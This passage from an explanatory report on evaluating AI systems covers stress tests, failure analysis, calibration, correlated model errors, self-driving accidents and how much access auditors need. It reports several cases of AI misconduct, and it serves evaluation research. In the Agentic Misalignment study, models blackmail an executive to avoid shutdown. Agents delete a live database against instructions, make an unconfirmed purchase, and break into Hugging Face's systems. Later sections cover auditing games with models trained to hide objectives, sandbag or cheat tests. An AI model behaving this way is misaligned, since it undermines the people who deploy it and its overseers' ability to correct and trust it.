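τ-bench contains everyday conflicts of this type. A customer might plead for a refund that the airline's policy forbids, or claim an authority that the agent can't verify. Anthropic tested much sharper ones in its *Agentic Misalignment* study, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues published in June 2025. They gave 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, control of email at invented companies and a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace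 it. Other emails revealed that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use this information.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Models almost never did anything harmful when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict with the company's goals. In some scenarios, just one of these pressures was enough to cause harmful behaviour. Explicit instructions against this behaviour reduced it but did not stop it.

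Critics object that the scenario is contrived, and Anthropic's researchers concede much of this. They left the models few options besides failing at the goal and doing harm, and they placed the compromising emails close to the news of the shutdown. In a story, a detail placed like that would matter to the plot, so a model trained to continue text might simply have been continuing the story. A real inbox contains thousands of irrelevant messages, and an employee could usually complain to someone. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

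Stress tests are supposed to be unusual. Car makers drive cars into concrete walls, which few drivers ever do, to learn what happens in a severe crash. If a developer claims that its model will not harm people to protect its own goals, one well-designed scenario is enough to refute the claim, even if the scenario is artificial. The comparison with models under no pressure also makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as random noise.

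Both sides are right about different claims. The study refutes the claim that these models would never behave this way, but its figure of 96 per cent does not estimate how often they would do so in an office. A low rate would not have been fully reassuring either, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. A more informative version would make the scenario less contrived in steps, by adding irrelevant emails, a manager to appeal to, or more time, and report when the blackmail stops. If it stopped once the model could appeal to a manager, giving the model that option would be an easy safeguard for a deployer.

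Agents have also crossed limits outside staged tests. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought something without the user's confirmation. Neither case involved blackmail or a threat to the model. Conflicts over ordinary permissions are probably a better starting point for most deployers, because they are common and a tester can easily see whether the agent stayed within its limits.

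### How to set the range and report the margin

A stress test says little if the tester chose the level of stress arbitrarily. If the system passes, the test may have been too easy, and if it fails, the conditions may be ones it will never meet. Testers can avoid both problems by measuring the safety margin, which is the distance between the hardest condition in the intended use and the point at which behaviour stops being acceptable. The procedure is:

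1. State the intended operating conditions, with a limit for each one.
2. Define acceptable behaviour as a number, before testing.
3. Choose one factor and keep the others within their normal range.
4. Test at the limit, then make that factor harder in steps until behaviour is no longer acceptable.
5. Report the distance from the limit to that point, along with the number of tests at each step.

The runway system described earlier provides an example, here with invented numbers. The manufacturer intends it for dry runways in daylight, with visibility of at least 800 metres. The autopilot can tolerate an error of 2 metres in the distance from the centre line, and the test requires that larger errors occur in fewer than 1 per cent of landings. The testers simulate 500 independent landings at each level of fog. For each level, they calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 per cent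 confidence.

| Visibility | Landings with an error above 2 metres | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 metres (the limit) | 0 of 500 | 0.6% |
| 600 metres | 0 of 500 | 0.6% |
| 500 metres | 1 of 500 | 0.9% |
| 400 metres | 12 of 500 | 3.9% |
| 300 metres | 71 of 500 | 17% |

The system meets the requirement at 500 metres and fails it at 400, so the margin is between 300 and 400 metres of visibility. The table also shows that failures become about six times as frequent as visibility falls from 400 to 300 metres, so a pilot who flies into thickening fog has little time to take over.

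If the testers had stopped at 800 metres, they would have known only that the failure rate at the limit was probably below 0.6 per cent. The first failure appeared only when visibility was 300 metres worse, and this margin gives them a reason to expect that the true rate at the limit is much lower. They can't tell from the margin how much lower, so an aviation regulator who wanted a rate of one in a million would still need other evidence.

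A margin for one factor can disappear when another factor changes. Suppose the testers repeat the series with the sun low on the horizon, which is also within the intended conditions, and the system now fails the requirement at 750 metres. The margin has shrunk to less than 50 metres. Nobody can test every combination, so the testers have to combine factors that are likely to occur together or to make each other worse. If the training data contains few images with both fog and low sun, they should test that combination early. They should also compare the simulated fog with real foggy landings, since a network may respond to details of the simulation.

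The same method works for some language systems. A hospital that uses a model to summarise letters of up to four pages could test it on letters of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pages and count the allergies missing from the summaries. Hostile inputs have no natural scale like pages or metres, so testers have to measure stress by the attackers' effort, and the resulting margin is reliable only if the attackers are skilled. For agents, testers could extend the Princeton fault test by raising the share of failed calls from 2 per cent to 5, 10 and 20 per cent, until the agents stop finishing their tasks. A deployer could then compare the breaking point with the failure rate in its own server logs.

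## How does it fail, and can the failures be anticipated?

Two systems with the same error rate can deserve very different amounts of trust, because their errors can have different consequences. For example, two programs that read chest X-rays might each be wrong on 50 scans in 1,000. One mostly mistakes old scars for tumours, which a second scan corrects. The other mostly misses tumours, so the patients go home untreated.

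Some failures are also easier to notice than others. If a program returns a blank report, somebody will look at the scan, but a wrong report that looks ordinary goes straight into the patient's file. Adelard warns that some AI faults have no visible symptom, as when an answer is wrong but highly plausible.

It also matters whether a failure repeats, as it did with Agents A and B. If a program always misses tumours behind the heart, a hospital can ask a doctor to check there. It can't do that for a program that misses a tumour on one run and finds it on the next, though running that program several times might help.

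Finally, one failure can affect many people at once. Radiologists differ in what they miss, but a program makes the same errors at every hospital that uses it, so a patient who goes to another hospital for a second opinion may get the same wrong answer.

### Listing failures in advance

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, with its cause, its effect and the chance that someone will notice. Engineers look for failure modes before an accident by using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). For each component, they:

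1. list its functions, meaning everything the rest of the system relies on it to do;
2. list the ways each function could fail, such as giving no output, a wrong output or a late one;
3. look for the causes of each failure;
4. trace its effect through the rest of the system to the people it could harm;
5. ask how a person or another component would detect it in time;
6. choose a control that prevents the failure or limits the harm.

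Here is part of an invented analysis of the runway system's network, which reports the distance from the centre line.

| Function | Failure | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the distance | The number stops changing | The camera feed freezes | The autopilot steers on old information | A timer detects identical images | Hand over to the pilot |
| Report the distance | The network follows an old painted line | Few training images show old markings | The aircraft drifts towards the edge | The output looks normal, but the pilot may see the drift | Compare with the satellite position |
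| Flag unreadable images | No flag in thick fog | Nobody labelled foggy images as unreadable | The autopilot relies on a guess | A separate program measures contrast | Ignore the cameras when contrast is low |

The frozen camera failure could occur in any system with a camera. The old painted line is a more typical failure for a trained network, because the output stays smooth and plausible and only a separate source of information can reveal the error. Engineers know why a camera freezes, but they can only guess that a shortage of training images with old markings caused this error until someone tests the network on such images.

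Teams often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings to decide what to fix first. A rare, easily noticed failure that could kill everyone on board (10 × 1 × 2) then gets the same score as a common nuisance (2 × 5 × 2). It's safer to look at severity separately.

FMEA starts from a list of functions, and nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose language model. The same model might write a poem, a contract or a summary of a patient's allergies, so an invented fact could be harmless or fatal. Adelard adds that it is hard to call a behaviour an error when nobody specified the right behaviour. It also doubts that anyone could identify every possible sequence of actions for a fully autonomous system, let alone work out which are safe.

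Adelard suggests an approach like medical diagnosis. Analysts start with the known "pathologies" of a type of AI, such as invented facts, and ask what harm each could do in a particular application and what symptoms an operator would see. The pathologies depend on the technology. A classifier that can answer only "tumour" or "no tumour" can't invent a reference, but it can be biased towards one answer. No established list exists yet, and Adelard recommends research to build one.

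A deployer can also make FMEA workable again by limiting what the system is used for. If a hospital uses a language model only to summarise letters, it can list what doctors need from a summary and analyse how each part could fail. The model's developer can't do this analysis for every customer.

### Does the system signal doubt when it is wrong?

Failures are much easier to detect if a system is less confident when it is wrong. Testers usually start by measuring calibration. They sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

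ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. A score of 0 is perfect.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still give confidence scores that don't help users find its errors. Suppose two programs each read 1,000 scans and get 900 right. The first reports 90 per cent confidence every time. The second reports 99 per cent confidence on 800 scans, of which it gets 792 right, and 54 per cent on the other 200, of which it gets 108 right. Both have an expected calibration error of 0. But a doctor who rechecks the second program's 200 doubtful scans will see 92 of its 100 errors, while a doctor who rechecks 200 of the first program's scans will see only about 20. Some of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested are more like the first program.

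*Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with real data. Researchers had trained a language model to sort scientific abstracts into 60 fields, as part of work on monitoring nuclear research. They tuned three methods of estimating its uncertainty to have almost the same calibration error, about 0.13, and accuracy was also similar, at 67 to 69 per cent. Each method also produced a set of likely fields for each abstract, which included the right field 70, 80 or 83 per cent of the time, depending on the method. Some of this difference may reflect the size of the sets, since a larger set is more likely to include the right field. The method that reached 83 per cent needed 217 minutes of computing, while the others took less than three.

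Explanations of a model's answers can be misleading too. Some tools highlight the parts of an input that most influenced the answer. When researchers used one on images of signals, experts expected it to highlight vertical stripes, and with one model it sometimes did. But Anderson and colleagues report that this model had been trained on ordinary photographs and was classifying the signals as "curtains".

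Adelard advises against treating any confidence value as a probability or using it to calculate reliability, because the value usually depends on the same component whose failure it is supposed to reveal. The advice seems too strict for familiar conditions, where testers can measure calibration directly, but it is good advice for unfamiliar ones. A network that is well calibrated in clear weather may produce wrong outputs with high confidence in fog.

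### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Developers often use a second model to check the first, which works best if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes by looking, for each pair of models, at the questions that both got wrong. It covered 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard and 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard.

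On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, which mostly had more options per question, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

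Faulty questions may explain some of this. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the true answer and the test will count it as a shared mistake, which could make their errors look more alike than they are. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used human judgements instead of an answer key to assess 20 models' ratings of how well CVs matched job descriptions.

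Checking one model's answers against another's misses more errors when the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 10 per cent of four-option questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1 per cent of questions, and they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. They then give the same wrong answer on 3 per cent of questions (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6), so comparing their answers misses nine times as many errors.

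Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking the other models' answers against its own. The judge scored weaker models too high, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It scored stronger models too low because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. An assessor who relies on such a judge should therefore have people check a sample of its marks for each model it judges.

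Adding more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

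The paper adds that 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model, and treats this as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about 99 per cent of the time.

Shared errors can also harm the same people repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, but if one model underrates a good applicant, the others may well do so too.

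### Are failures on long tasks systematic or erratic?

Repeating a task with the same model can also reveal errors, provided that they vary from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether they do. Most of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

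error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one, so it captures systematic failure. Variance measures how much the runs differ, so it captures erratic failure. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "incoherence", which is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

For example, suppose an agent writes a program that passes a certain test in a fraction p of runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p. The squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence is

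p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

An agent that fails this test half the time has an incoherence of 0.5, and one that fails one run in ten has an incoherence of 0.9.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Failures became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which may partly explain this. But when the researchers split each task's runs into a shorter and a longer half, the longer runs failed more erratically, with similar accuracy.

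Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more erratic, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, one successful run of a long task is weak evidence that the next will succeed. Averaging repeated answers to a question can reduce this inconsistency. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, but the bias stayed the same. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't always be undone.

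Their conclusion depends on the tasks they chose. These had clear goals, and the researchers believed that what training rewarded was close to what developers wanted. They worry that systematic errors will dominate when the two differ, as when a model learns to cheat for a reward. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, two models consistently chose blackmail, doing so in almost every run.

The measure also can't distinguish a rare accident from a rare hostile act. By the formula above, an agent that sabotages one program in 100 has an incoherence of 0.99, whatever the reason. The study is good evidence that ordinary mistakes become less predictable on long tasks, but it doesn't rule out harmful behaviour that appears only occasionally.

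### From a wrong classification to an accident

Accident investigations show how a failure can pass through a whole system. In March 2018, a test car with Uber's driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software recorded:

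| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
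| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. The designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside marked crossings.

When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms and expected the human operator to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. The collision was already unavoidable within the software's braking limits, and the design did not allow full braking just to make an impact less severe. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

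By the NTSB's figures for those limits, it would have needed to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop in time. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been paying attention. It named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors.

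Uber's engineers could have anticipated much of this without understanding a neural network. An FMEA might well have listed a changing classification as a failure, and tracing its effect through the code would have revealed the lost positions. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep those positions and gradually removed the one-second delay. When it simulated the accident with newer software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms.

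Five years later, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi stopped but wrongly classified the accident as a side-impact collision. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, seriously injuring her. Pulling over would be sensible after many minor collisions, but it was dangerous here because the car had misidentified the collision.

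Cruise then failed to explain clearly what had happened. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 employees had received information about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. In several briefings, including those for two regulators, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly.

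California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the accident. Fortune reports that Cruise withdrew its cars across the country, and that its owner, General Motors, replaced nearly all of Cruise's managers and laid off almost a quarter of Cruise's staff.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, adds that the firm's report documents Cruise's internal discussions in detail but does not cover those at General Motors. An assessor who relies on a company's incident reports needs to know that the company will include the worst details.

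Waymo has since had a failure that affected its whole fleet. In December 2025, it recalled the software in more than 3,000 driverless cars because they could illegally pass stopped school buses. The federal road safety regulator had opened an inquiry that October. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty violations that autumn, some after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. The cars apparently hit nobody, so the fault would not have shown up in Waymo's excellent crash statistics.

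### Failing safely

A system that sometimes fails can still limit the harm by abstaining (giving no answer), handing over control or stopping. In the earlier X-ray example, the second program could leave its 200 doubtful scans to a doctor and be right on 99 per cent of the rest. The doctor would then have to read a fifth of the scans, and abstaining works only if the doubtful cases include most of those the program would get wrong.

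Handing over control usually means handing it to a person. Adelard points out that a conventional program is unlikely to be available as a backup, because if one could do the job, the deployer would probably have used it instead. The person needs enough time to understand the situation and act, but Uber's operator had only a fifth of a second.

Stopping can be safe for a car on a quiet street, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Designers also have to decide exactly what "stopping" involves. In the Cruise accident, the robotaxi would have done less harm if it had stayed where it first came to rest. A safe response needs its own analysis and tests, including tests of what happens when the system activates it by mistake. A guard, a simpler component that limits what the AI can do, may help to trigger the response.

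There is less evidence that people reliably catch an AI system's errors than plans for human supervision suggest. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine that usually works. One crash can't show how often supervisors miss errors, but they might miss them because the more reliable a system is, the less practice they get at catching its errors. If a system makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions and a reviewer checks 200 decisions a day, the reviewer will encounter one only every 50 working days, on average.

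Adelard divides supervision into steps that include suspecting a problem, telling someone who can act, confirming the error, finding its cause and stopping further harm. It thinks the most realistic arrangement in the nuclear industry is for a person to approve the system's main decisions. But this may not work for a system that has to act quickly or process large amounts of data.

After the crash, Uber put two people in each test car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and reported it to a supervisor. These changes make inattention less likely, but an assessor still needs to know how many errors the supervisors catch.

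One way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant known errors in their normal work. If they catch 70 out of 100, human review misses about 30% of errors. That figure applies only to errors like the planted ones, and reviewers may do worse on plausible mistakes that nobody thought to include.

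## How much access to the design does an assessor need?

Researchers can test assessors the way they test human reviewers, by planting errors. They build a fault into a model, give the model to people or programs that don't know what the fault is, and record which kinds of access help them find it. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, the only team that failed was the one without the model's weights and training data. In another, the most successful tools did not use the model's internals.

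### Model, information and time

Accounts of outside testing often describe access with one word, such as "black-box", but Charnock and colleagues divide it into three parts: what the assessor can do with the model, what the developer tells the assessor about it, and how long the assessor has. They combine these into three access levels.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Send prompts and read answers, including the model's written reasoning; try checkpoints and a version that doesn't refuse; switch off safety filters | Also fine-tune the model, change how it picks words, and see word probabilities | Also read and change activations, and fine-tune towards any chosen objective |
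| Training data | Topics and sources left out, dangerous topics included, fields covered in fine-tuning | Same as AL1 | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the developer selected them |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

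They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code doesn't specify what access each standard requires.

Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, so an assessor who reports "grey-box access" should also list what the developer allowed. AL2 adds no information about training data. An assessor at that level might learn that a developer had fine-tuned a model on programming examples, but not that they contained security flaws. Even the AL3 lists omit the reward used in reinforcement learning.

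Time limits how much use an assessor can make of documents and other access. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. But during a longer assessment, the developer may still be changing the model, so the version the assessor tests may differ from the one customers get.

### Looking for planted faults

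In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which did not, could only send prompts to the model and read its answers. That team lacked both the training data and the weights, so the result can't show which of the two it needed, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that assessors need the training data.

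*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means performing below true ability in a test, which could hide a model's dangerous skill. Three or four auditors received the weights of five models but no information about how the models had been trained. Two of the models were sandbagging on at least one test, and the other three were harmless.

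The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, small programs that here looked for signs of deception in a model's activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90 per cent confident that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and the only model they recommended for release, Cedar, was one of the sandbaggers. The probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but they had also raised false alarms, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

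In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours, could train the models, and could use up to 16 worked answers from a stronger model. After they trained Cedar on a single correct answer, its scores rose sharply, and they raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25 to 96 per cent. Their overall result improved only to two out of five.

That score depends partly on where Taylor and colleagues set the threshold. The auditors put the chance of sandbagging at 49 per cent for both a harmless model and the second sandbagger, so they were counted as right about the first and wrong about the second. They also ran out of time, and never trained one of the harmless models or trained any model on the hacking test where the second sandbagger was hiding its ability. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have corrected both mistakes. Some false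 alarms would have remained, because harmless models sometimes improved after training too. Training on a correct answer was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

One game with one team can't give an error rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit more than 11,000 times. They trained copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was to praise the work of Anthropic's researchers uncritically but treat everyone else normally. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using 3,000 example conversations for some copies and 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour for others. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess, so the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

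The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages that the model writes in the user's role | 53.2% |
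| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the tester supplies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, but they require more access than a customer's chat window provides. They also depended on a second AI model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

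Tools that read or changed the activations helped in some cases. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained with documents and the weaker method against confessing, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger method. The agent often failed to use what the tools found. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A tool that reads activations found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

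These rates don't measure false alarms, the main weakness of the human auditors, because every model in the benchmark had something to find and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

### Can more questions replace a look inside?

An assessor can sometimes make up for limited access by asking the system more questions, but this can take too long. For example, an assessor who can see word probabilities can calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer. If that chance is one in a million, an assessor who can't see the probabilities would need to run the same prompt about three million times to be fairly sure of seeing the answer once. At one run per second, that takes longer than the 20 working days in AL1.

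In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured trades of this kind. They built probes to carry out three audit tasks and varied three resources:

- Access is how far the probe can see into the model, from the final answer back through its layers.
- Data is the number of queries, each with the model's response.
- Computing power is the number of adjustable weights in the probe.

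They trained a probe with every combination of these resources and recorded how well it did. Combinations with the same best score, P, form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve runs from many queries and little access to few queries and more access, an assessor can substitute one resource for the other. If P stays the same as access increases, the extra access does not help with that task.

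The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second was to detect a dishonest developer. An example would be a bank that, when an auditor sends an applicant's details to its credit model, secretly returns the model's answer for a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. The third was to detect when a language model was lying about whether a statement was true. Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers for the first two tasks and four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights for the third.

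| Task | More queries | A larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Swapped answers (AUC) | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| Lies (AUC) | Rises by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by at most 0.035 | Rises by 0.13 with the first layer revealed, then by 0.01 or less per layer |

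The first result holds because a fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an assessor can measure it as precisely as necessary without seeing how the model produced them. If the assessor sends n queries, half for each group, and the model answers yes or no, the typical error in the measured gap is at most about 1/√n, which is 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000.

More queries can't replace access to the model's internal layers in the second task. Either decision is plausible for any one applicant, so a probe that saw only the decisions did no better than chance, however many it saw. The internal layers carry traces of the applicant details the model actually received, which differ from those the auditor sent.

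When detecting lies, an assessor could, up to a point, use more transcripts to compensate for less access to internal layers, and vice versa. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probes reached an AUC of 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and the layer closest to the output, they reached 0.92. Adding that one layer therefore helped more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. The trade-off varied between the four models, and for one of them, Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

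The probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lie that the probes had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model deliberately chooses a wrong answer to avoid causing harm, two models' probes fell to about chance level, and access to the internal layers made the results worse. The extra detail had apparently let the probes learn features specific to one kind of lie.

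Goyal and colleagues say that trades like these leave room for negotiation, since a developer that refuses access to internals could offer more queries instead. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that one form of access can replace another, because some faults are very hard to detect from outputs, even with the full dataset. The experiments support both positions, depending on the task. However, the researchers worked in ideal conditions, where they knew the right answers and could train the probes on them, while an assessor of a real model often has no labelled examples of lying to use.

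### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the assessor looked for | Who looked | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | An unknown objective | Four human teams | Weights and training data together |
| Taylor and colleagues | Sandbagging, among harmless models | One human team | Training the model on a correct answer |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An unknown behaviour | An AI agent | Many varied prompts in unusual formats |
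| Goyal and colleagues | A known property | A probe trained on examples | Queries for fairness, internals for swapped answers and lies |

Access to internal layers helped Goyal and colleagues' probes a lot but Sheshadri and colleagues' agent very little. The most likely reason is that the probes were trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the agent had to work out from scratch what the behaviour was. The probes also lost much of their advantage on lies unlike those they were trained on.

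AuditBench's results are also weak evidence against granting white-box access. An assessor with the weights can still use every black-box tool, so extra access can do harm only by wasting time or suggesting false leads. The AuditBench agent was prone to both. The honesty tool, for instance, often produced confessions to misconduct the models had never learned, which the agent then investigated. A more capable assessor might use the same tools better, but nobody has shown this yet on these models.

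The training data may matter more than the comparison suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues did not show it to the agent, but their best tools partly recovered it. One tool had the model continue raw text, which tends to produce text like its training documents. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in over 80 per cent of runs on the models trained on documents. When the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write messages as a user, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version. On the models trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. An assessor with the data could have read those conversations directly.

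Researchers planted all these faults, mostly through narrow fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes only a small part of a model's internal processing, so the faults may be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary development. Taylor and colleagues say their sandbagging models may also have been easier to unlock than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

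The amount of access that an assessor needs therefore depends on the claim:

- If a bank claims that its model approves men and women at the same rate, the assessor needs mainly outputs, and enough of them.
- If a developer claims that a model can't help with a dangerous task, the assessor needs to be able to fine-tune it, because prompting may not bring out an ability that the model has.
- If the assessor doubts that the answers come from the model in question, more prompts won't settle the matter. The assessor needs internal signals or control over how the model runs.
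- If a developer claims to have found the cause of a fault and removed it, the assessor needs the training data, rewards and logs. The finished model can show that the fault is absent in tests, but not why.

### What developers allow

Developers usually allow less than this. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no public record of a company giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model, more than 20 working days, or more information about training data than AL1 requires. Some companies had gone beyond AL1 in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of their design and known weaknesses. In another case, OpenAI told the evaluation organisation METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

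Some developers now plan to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Goyal and colleagues expect these evaluators to see more than other third parties but to be less independent. Anthropic announced a partnership of this kind with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026.

The terms of most assessments are confidential, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of one in detail. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

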